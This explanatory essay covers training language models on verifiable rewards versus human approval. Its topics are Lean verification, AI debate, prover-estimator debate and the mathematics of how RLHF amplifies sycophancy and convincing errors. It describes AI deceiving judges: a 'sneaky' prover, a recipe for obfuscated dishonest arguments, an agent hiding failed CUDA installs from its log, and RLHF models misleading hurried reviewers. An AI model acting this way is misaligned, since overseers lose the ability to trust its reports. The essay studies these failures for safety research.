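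Lean determines whether the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the code by breaking the argument into steps basic enough for a computer to verify mechanically. The aim, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, is to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". Human approval has been less thorough. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

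People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but this takes much less reading than checking the whole argument. For an earlier OpenAI release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that checking the translation means reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. But the translation can go wrong. In May 2026, Meta released what it described as formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, which turned out to be full of errors.

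Lean also checks only what someone has formalised. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its standard smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers go further and claim infinitely many counterexamples. Only about a third of the hundreds of results that OpenAI published on October 6 came with formal proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

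A correct proof also does not guarantee that anyone understands it. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that mathematicians said they learned little from OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Rotating needles in space* (Tao, 2026) explains for a general audience how Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl came to prove the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. For its own proof of the conjecture in every dimension, OpenAI, by contrast, published what it called "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of it.

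These results show how much a proof checker can certify, but they are weak evidence for RLVR as a training method. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the October 6 release did not explain how OpenAI trained the model, what procedure it followed or how often it failed. He thought the system might be a step towards general intelligence or only a clever use of Lean in a field where answers are easy to verify.

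### The check has to capture the goal

The case for RLVR depends on the check accepting all the answers people want and no others. Lean comes close to meeting this condition when the goal is a true theorem and somebody has carefully read the formal statement.

A correct number is not proof of sound reasoning, since some of the right answers in Uesato and colleagues' experiment came from faulty steps. Programming tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and a learner can pass a Spanish exam without being able to hold a conversation. Developers also face faulty tests, reward hacking and tasks they can mark only with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging an answer. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at tasks that a verifier can evaluate effectively, but they name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build.

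## The case for independent checking

When no answer key or proof checker fits a task, somebody has to read the work and decide whether it is right. That person often has only the model's account and the evidence the model selected. Supporters of the third view see this as the main fault in training on approval. Extra time helps a judge little if the flaw lies in something the answer leaves out. Supporters would therefore separate producing an answer from checking it. *Independent checking* means reaching a verdict without relying on the producer's presentation of the answer.

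Recent experiments show that people may gain little from hearing only one side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), an AI adviser argued for one of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, defending the false one half the time. People chose the right statement 51% of the time beforehand and 49% afterwards. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19. Among people who started with mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the AI adviser disagreed with them.

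Independent checking can take several forms:

- Running the work, for example by executing a program on test cases that its author did not choose.
- Looking up the sources, by opening the cited document or having a program compare each quotation with the original.
- Solving the problem again, with a second person or model that sees the question but not the first answer.
- Paying a critic, whose reward depends on finding faults.

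RLVR already runs the work when it rewards code for passing tests. The other forms can reach work that no test covers completely.

A second check helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. Model A in the earlier example was right 60% of the time, and its judges accepted 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Suppose an answer now needs the approval of two such judges whose mistakes are unrelated. Both will accept a right answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and a wrong one 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The share of accepted answers that are wrong drops from 23% to about 12%, but the share of right answers that are rejected rises from 10% to 19%.

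Related errors are a practical worry when models check models. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI systems with the same weights, training data and training process will tend to make such errors. The paper is about AI systems doing safety research, where it argues that people could combine many individually sound results into a badly overconfident conclusion.

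### Critics and invented faults

In two early studies, OpenAI tested the simplest arrangement, in which a model criticises and a person decides. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in summaries. People who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The researchers also found signs that the models could detect flaws they left out of their critiques.

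McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. For naturally occurring mistakes in model-written code, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than the paid reviewers did, but it reported some that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than it did alone and caught about as many real ones.

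When a critic invents a fault, the judge either wastes time checking it or rejects a good answer without checking. A critic rewarded for persuading the judge also has a reason to exaggerate. One remedy is to let the producer of the answer respond, which turns the criticism into a debate.

### Debate as a game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on the following game:

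1. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The debate supplies the reward during training. Afterwards, the model can simply answer the question.

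"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two agents, Alice and Bob, advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to know about the passport problem or its solution before the debate, and knew about neither. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of answering Bob, she would have lost, because Bali was already enough to defeat Alaska. The debate follows one line of argument, and each agent has an incentive to steer it towards the other's weakest point.

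The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story because an honest opponent can refute it by exposing a single false part. Irving and his co-authors present this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Counting prime numbers shows the advantage most clearly. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all. Alice has to split her total, so she says that 41,538 lie in the lower half of the range and 36,962 in the upper half. The second figure is too high, so Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to split it again. She can move the error around but can't remove it, because her figures must add up to her total. After about 20 halvings, the disputed range contains a single number, and the judge only has to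 check whether it is prime.

The general result uses the same idea. Let H be a judge who can check only simple statements about a question q. With one statement x from Alice and one reply y from Bob, Alice can win exactly when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = true

Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every", which lets the judge settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect players and enough turns, a judge limited to fast computations can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees only an answer and one supporting argument can settle the problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

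### How well people judge debates

People are not ideal judges, and the newest studies give mixed results. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, some participants read a debate between two copies of the same model instead of hearing from a single adviser. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. It started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to hold a mistaken belief about the general topic. Random guessing would have given 50%, so accuracy after the debate was less than eight points above chance.

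Combining verdicts helped more. When the researchers pooled participants' votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy went from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Talking the debate over in a group added nothing. Debate also brought no consistent benefit when weaker language models were the judges. (Training models through debate in front of such a judge, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, is a separate matter.)

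*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether rhetoric can win a debate. The 369 participants read debates about who was guilty in a detective story they had not seen. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use a persuasive trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the guilty suspect or an innocent one. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

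Participants were also right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first, compared with 41% when it spoke second. This gap is harder to interpret because there were only four stories and the speaking order stayed the same within each one, so some of the difference may come from the stories themselves. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as motive.

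Older studies found much higher accuracy. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Debaters could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task with language models as debaters.

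| Judge accuracy | Debaters | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The benefit may have been missing with GPT-4 because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges got 87% of the questions right when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes with a single human adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge failed to get the key evidence out of them.

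Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, this time with a language model as judge. Greater persuasiveness made the judge more accurate when the models debated and less accurate when a single model advised it. This is the best evidence for the central claim about lying, although it comes from one kind of task.

Other debate experiments failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey from Google DeepMind, lists two early studies with human debaters that found no significant improvement. It also cites mostly negative results from debates about code with judges who could not program.

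One likely reason for the high scores in 2023 and 2024 is that debaters could show the judge verified passages from a text. In the 2026 studies, judges had to rely on the debaters' own claims about the facts. The earlier judges were also better prepared. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the best 21, whereas each participant in the 2026 studies judged a single debate. The experiments can't separate these explanations, but the first would support the case for independent checking, because without verified evidence the judge still has to choose between two presentations.

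### Arguments too long to search

Bob wins the prime-counting debate because he can always tell which half of the range has the wrong count. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates on physics questions in which the honest debater could not tell where the error was. They call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*: a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

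RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography, illustrates how a debater can know that an argument is flawed without being able to locate the flaw. Quick tests show that the number is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors, which are extremely hard to find. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't say which without finding a factor. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help. In an argument of 1,000 steps with one flaw, a judge would have to inspect 900 steps for a 90% chance of finding the flaw.

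Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular trick to fool a judge, because a proof about primes looks so different from a claim about unknown factors. Their physics examples were harder to tell apart from honest arguments. They give a general recipe for making them:

1. Start with the answer to be defended.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
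3. Argue that the claim is true and that it supports the answer.
4. Repeat the process with the new claim.

After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected a stock of false claims from which almost anything follows.

The judge can't distrust all long arguments, because some honest ones are just as long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that those must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether or not the argument is honest, the judge sees a complicated argument whose individual steps nearly always hold up. The earlier theorem avoided this difficulty by assuming that the players had unlimited computing power.

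### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely it is to be true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right.
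2. She breaks the disputed claim into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one of them for the next round.

When the claim is small enough, a person judges it. Alice's reward at that point is

direction × (verdict − Bob's estimate)

The direction is +1 if Alice called Bob's estimate too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose Bob's estimate is 0.9 and Alice calls it too high. She gains 0.9 if the claim is false and loses 0.1 if it is true. If such claims are true 90% of the time, her average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to test whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other.

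Suppose Alice offers ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that one of them is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. His estimates then imply that Alice's argument fails, even though he thinks each claim is probably true. Alice can't profit from challenging any of his estimates unless she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

But Bob could use the same estimates against an honest argument. Even if all ten claims were true, he could deny the conclusion by doubting each one a little. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore holds only if her argument is stable. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each supporting claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε.

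An argument that needs all ten of its claims has ρ = 10, so a 10% doubt about each can overturn it completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most published studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. A 10% doubt about each study would then overturn the conclusion at most 40% of the time.

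They prove two results for a debate with d levels of splitting:

- If Alice is honest, knows the answers to her own claims and has a stable argument, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that holds her average reward to at most (her share of right answers)/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error.

Alice therefore earns almost nothing on average for wrong answers. The second result holds even when her argument is unstable, so the method rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones. Three of the co-authors corrected the definition of stability because of an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, and the July 2026 version contains the repaired proof.

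The guarantees have practical limits. The proof's limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 8 for each claim in a round, which comes to 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few claims at a time. More rounds of splitting also shrink her guaranteed reward. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096, which is so small that noise in training could easily hide it.

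In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, an informal account of the first version, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the method does not solve her original examples. Her concern had always been how to recognise the honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and a rule that rejects both does not solve this problem. How often true conclusions have stable arguments is an open question. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that they do when enough independent evidence supports them, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent.

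Irving added in the same discussion that Bob has to know what Alice knows, which developers can arrange by using the same model or a similar one for both. This weakens the reason for having a second checker. Two copies of a model are well placed to detect each other's deception, but they probably share blind spots, and a debate can't expose a mistake that neither side detects. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, say that existing forms of debate have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related.

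### Training for answers that are easy to check

A developer can train the model that writes the answers to make them easier to check, instead of improving the checker. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

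As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no people took part in the training. But when training rewarded only correctness, the solutions became harder for people to check.

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the same model did when it trained for correctness alone. Whether that loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed error would do. As the sneaky prover improved, people also became worse at spotting the mistakes in its solutions.

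## Why training on approval can favour convincing errors

In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the sneaky prover earned its reward for wrong answers that looked right. Nobody sets that goal in ordinary RLHF, but training on human approval can create the same incentive by accident. It happens in three stages:

1. Judges overlook a certain kind of error, or even prefer the answers that contain it.
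2. The reward model learns to predict these choices, so it gives such answers higher scores.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the errors multiply with them.

Shapira and colleagues worked out the mathematics for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Their result about the third stage applies to any behaviour that can be measured in an answer, including other kinds of convincing error. They assume unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the exact optimum, conditions that real training only approximates.

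### From judges' choices to a gap in scores

Suppose a model answers a question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. Only comparisons between a correct answer and a wrong one can show whether wrong answers as a group should score higher than correct ones.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each win rate in a mixed pair implies a gap in scores:

gap = log(win rate / loss rate)

A wrong answer that beats a right one 62% of the time should therefore score about 0.5 higher. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the reward model can fit the judges' choices exactly, the difference between the average scores of wrong and right answers equals the average of these gaps over all pairs of one wrong and one right answer. If the fit is imperfect, wrong answers still score higher on average as long as the judges' bias is large compared with the reward model's errors.

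The group of answers that judges choose more often doesn't always score higher on average. Suppose nine in ten wrong answers are convincing and beat right answers 60% of the time, for a score gap of +0.41. The remaining one in ten are blatantly wrong and win only 1% of the time, for a gap of −4.60. Judges then choose the wrong answer in about 54% of mixed pairs, but the reward model scores wrong answers slightly lower on average, with a mean gap of −0.09, because the few large negative gaps outweigh the many small positive ones.

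Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a judge might prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake. The answer may feel kinder or more supportive, even to a judge who knows better, or the judge may share the mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens with user feedback, because separate annotators would be less likely to hold the same false belief. The researchers did not test this conjecture.

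### How training multiplies the gap

The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a simple form. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a weight that depends on its score:

new probability = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average weight under the starting policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here a larger β means more optimisation pressure.

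Say the starting policy gives convincing wrong answers 40% of the time and right answers 60% of the time. The reward model scores the wrong ones 1.5 and the right ones 1.0. With β = 2, the calculation goes as follows:

- Wrong answers have a weight of e^3, or about 20.1, and 0.4 × 20.1 = 8.03.
- Right answers have a weight of e^2, or about 7.4, and 0.6 × 7.4 = 4.43.
- Z is the sum, 12.47, so the wrong share is now 8.03 / 12.47, or about 64%.

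If the scores are the other way round, the same pressure cuts the wrong share to about 20%.

| β | Wrong share when wrong answers score 0.5 higher | Wrong share when right answers score 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 52% | 29% |
| 2 | 64% | 20% |
| 5 | 89% | 5% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.4% |

For any behaviour, Shapira and colleagues show that

change in the behaviour's frequency = Cov(behaviour, weight) / Z

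Cov is the covariance under the starting policy, which is the average of behaviour times weight minus the product of their averages. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights. In the example, the behaviour is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the covariance is 8.03 − 0.4 × 12.47 = 3.05. Dividing by Z gives 0.24, which is the rise in the share of wrong answers from 40% to 64%. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

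The weight matters more than the average score because it grows exponentially. In the example with a few blatant errors, the reward model scored wrong answers lower on average, and very light pressure would make them rarer. But at β = 1, the share of wrong answers rises from 40% to 47%. Blatant errors fall from 4% of all answers to less than 0.1%, while convincing ones rise from 36% to 47%. Someone who checked only for blatant errors would conclude that the model had improved.

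Returning the highest-scoring of N sampled answers (best-of-N selection) has a similar effect, but it depends only on the order of the scores, so a gap of 0.01 matters as much as a larger one. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right and wrong answers always outscore right ones, the selected answer is right only when every sample is right. It is therefore wrong 64% of the time with two samples and 87% of the time with four.

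### When the errors do not grow

Optimisation pressure amplifies a bias in the scores but does not create one. If right answers reliably score higher, more pressure makes the model more accurate, as the last column of the table shows. This is the best argument against the claim that RLHF inevitably teaches models to mislead. It is also why better judging can help so much, since judges can make some mistakes as long as right answers still get the larger weights.

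Under strong pressure, a few high-scoring right answers can be enough to reduce the share of wrong answers. Suppose every wrong answer scores 1, nine in ten right answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Right answers average only 0.3, so light pressure favours wrong ones, and at β = 0.5 their share rises from 40% to 45%. At β = 2, the right answers that score 3 become much more common, and the share of wrong answers falls to 11%. A developer who measured only the effect of mild training could therefore wrongly expect stronger training to produce more wrong answers.

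Amplification is also weak when the starting policy already answers almost uniformly. The change in the wrong share is proportional to

wrong share × right share × (average weight of wrong answers − average weight of right answers)

The product of the two shares is 0.24 when 40% of answers are wrong but about 0.01 when 1% are. With the original scores and β = 2, a wrong share of 1% rises to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues say that a confident starting policy effectively eliminates the problem, but this depends on the pressure, since at β = 10 the same 1% would rise to 60%. Only an answer that the starting policy never gives is certain not to be amplified.

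### A penalty for agreement

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ

λ = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

If λ would be negative, the penalty is zero, because training is already reducing agreement. If the wrong answers in the main example agree with the user, λ is ½ × log(20.1 / 7.4) = 0.5. The penalty lowers their score from 1.5 to 1.0, so they stay at 40%.

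The researchers prove that this is the smallest correction that works. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy does, it gives the one with the smallest KL divergence from the result of ordinary training. The model should therefore keep most of what it learned from the rest of the reward. But the correction only prevents an increase in agreement with false beliefs, so a model that started out agreeing with 40% of users' mistakes still does so.

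Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computing power, so the researchers also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be hard when a user only hints at a view or an answer supports it through what it leaves out. The policy may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, since a penalty on all agreement would penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right.

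Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They point to a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. No one has yet tested how much of a model's other abilities the smallest correction preserves, compared with cruder penalties. The method would also be hard to extend to convincing errors in general, because a developer who could detect those automatically could penalise them directly.

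### Which answers do reward models prefer?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA (general knowledge) and AQuA (algebra). In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat and saying they thought it could. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

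For each prompt, the researchers instructed a model to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 correcting the mistake. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from roughly 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. The answers written to support the user averaged a higher score on about 30–40% of prompts. This rate was similar across question sets and reward models, and the larger reward models did no better. The bias toward agreement was slightly stronger when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer.

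The scores favoured correction on most prompts, but the exceptions were common enough to matter. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of this language model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its starting version.

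The 30–40% figure could be too high or too low. The instructions to support or correct the user may also have changed the answers' tone and length, and a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would seem to favour agreement. The researchers did not control for this. The best-of-N result is less surprising because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, but it still shows that a bias measured on one model's answers can predict another model's behaviour.

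### The true score rises, then falls

We have assumed so far that the reward model copies its judges exactly, but real reward models also make their own mistakes, and optimisation exploits these too. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used GPT-3 models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge and treated its score as the true, or "gold", score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against these smaller models, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

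The gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the smaller model's score kept going up. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let a and b be constants fitted to the data. The curves are:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

For best-of-n, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. It then falls and would return to zero at d = 5. In the reinforcement learning formula, the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

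Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the work to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. It reports that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the gold score. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore does not avoid overoptimization.

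Random noise in the scores can't by itself explain the fall. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, with both normally distributed, each extra point would bring half a point of real improvement. Progress would be slower but would never reverse. Gao and colleagues think the fall mostly comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers.

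Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given distance from the starting policy, so it worked much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same distance d into k rounds, with new comparisons and a retrained reward model as the policy changes, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score.

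More comparison data brings rapidly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest gold score a policy reached grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern held for both best-of-N selection and the exponential weighting that Shapira and colleagues analyse.

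Their theory explains this by treating training on M comparisons, which cover at most 2M different answers, as similar to picking the best of a limited sample. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of n answers lies at most √(2 × log n) standard deviations above the average, a bound that grows very slowly with n. The theory also suggests that the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted, should grow with log M, so doubling the comparisons justifies increasing it by about 0.7. For the smallest reward models, though, the data could not clearly distinguish √(log M) from log M.

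Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's preference. They found the same pattern, with a slightly looser fit.

These label errors were random. Neither experiment could detect mistakes that human judges share, because the gold score was a reward model's output. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and that the experimental setup leaves this out. If the gold model had scored convincing errors highly, the gold score would have risen as those errors became more common.

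### Judges who see only part of the work

A judge may also reward the wrong thing because some of the evidence is missing. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied judges who see only part of what an AI system did, such as a log of its actions, and have to guess the rest. Training then favours whatever leads the judge to believe things went well.

One of their examples is an agent that installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that depends on it. The driver is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails, and each outcome is equally likely. The agent can also suppress error messages, but the user dislikes concealment, so a failure then subtracts 6 points instead of 5. If the installation fails with errors suppressed, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing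 the driver. When the judge sees such a log, they think there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure.

| What the agent does | Real average value | Average value as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after installing the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, although logging them is better for the user. To prevent this, the judge would have to believe that a log showing no errors hides a failure more than 83% of the time. Extra time to study the log would not help, because the hidden error does not appear in it.

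A more suspicious judge causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. A judge who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure will value this choice at −4.4. The judge rates the agent higher if it tries CUDA and openly logs the likely failure, which has a real average value of −2.5. To avoid looking dishonest, the agent makes a choice whose real value is 3.5 points lower than that of stopping.

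Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation*, where the judge overestimates the work more than before, and the second *overjustification*, where the agent sacrifices real value so that the judge underestimates the work less. Overjustification can also be showy effort. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, which keeps the supervisor better informed but leaves no time for the more useful discussion of what to do next.

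They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best to the judge differs from the one that really is best, provided that the same events always produce the same log. The reason is simple arithmetic:

apparent value − real value = average overestimate − average underestimate

RLHF selects a policy with a higher apparent value and a lower real value than the best policy. Apparent value minus real value is therefore larger for the selected policy, so its overestimate must be larger, its underestimate must be smaller, or both.

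The obvious remedy is to show the judge everything. When that is impossible, a developer could try to model the judge's beliefs and correct for them. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had produced a poor policy, giving the learning system the judge's exact beliefs. The system found the best policy in three of them, though they acknowledge that one success was partly luck. It failed in the version of the CUDA example shown in the table, where the agent kept hiding its failures. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the system couldn't learn from the judge's choices how the user values each case separately.

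## Whether approval training has misled people in practice

In theory, approval training increases errors that judges prefer or overlook. To test this in practice, researchers need people to judge a model's answers from before and after training, on questions whose correct answers are known.

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. They also tested whether a model could mislead people, but Wen and colleagues point out that this test used a prompt telling the model to deceive. The test therefore showed what a model could do on request, but not whether training had taught it to mislead people.

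### Two tasks with hurried judges

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would lead a model to mislead people without being instructed to. Their reading task used passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five people with no time limit had determined which was right. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, chose an answer and argued for it.

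They trained two copies of this model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from human verdicts on similar arguments, verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected for their debate experiments, and the other had learned from Arena votes. For programming, they trained a coding model of the same size to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, the proxy that imitated their judges' habits.

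Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, kept those who did well in a trial round, and paid more for correct verdicts. The judges did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

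| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time, although the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection. Approval in that case rose by only 6 points, while the false positive rate rose by 24. Since roughly half the answers were wrong, the judges had probably also started to reject more of the correct ones.

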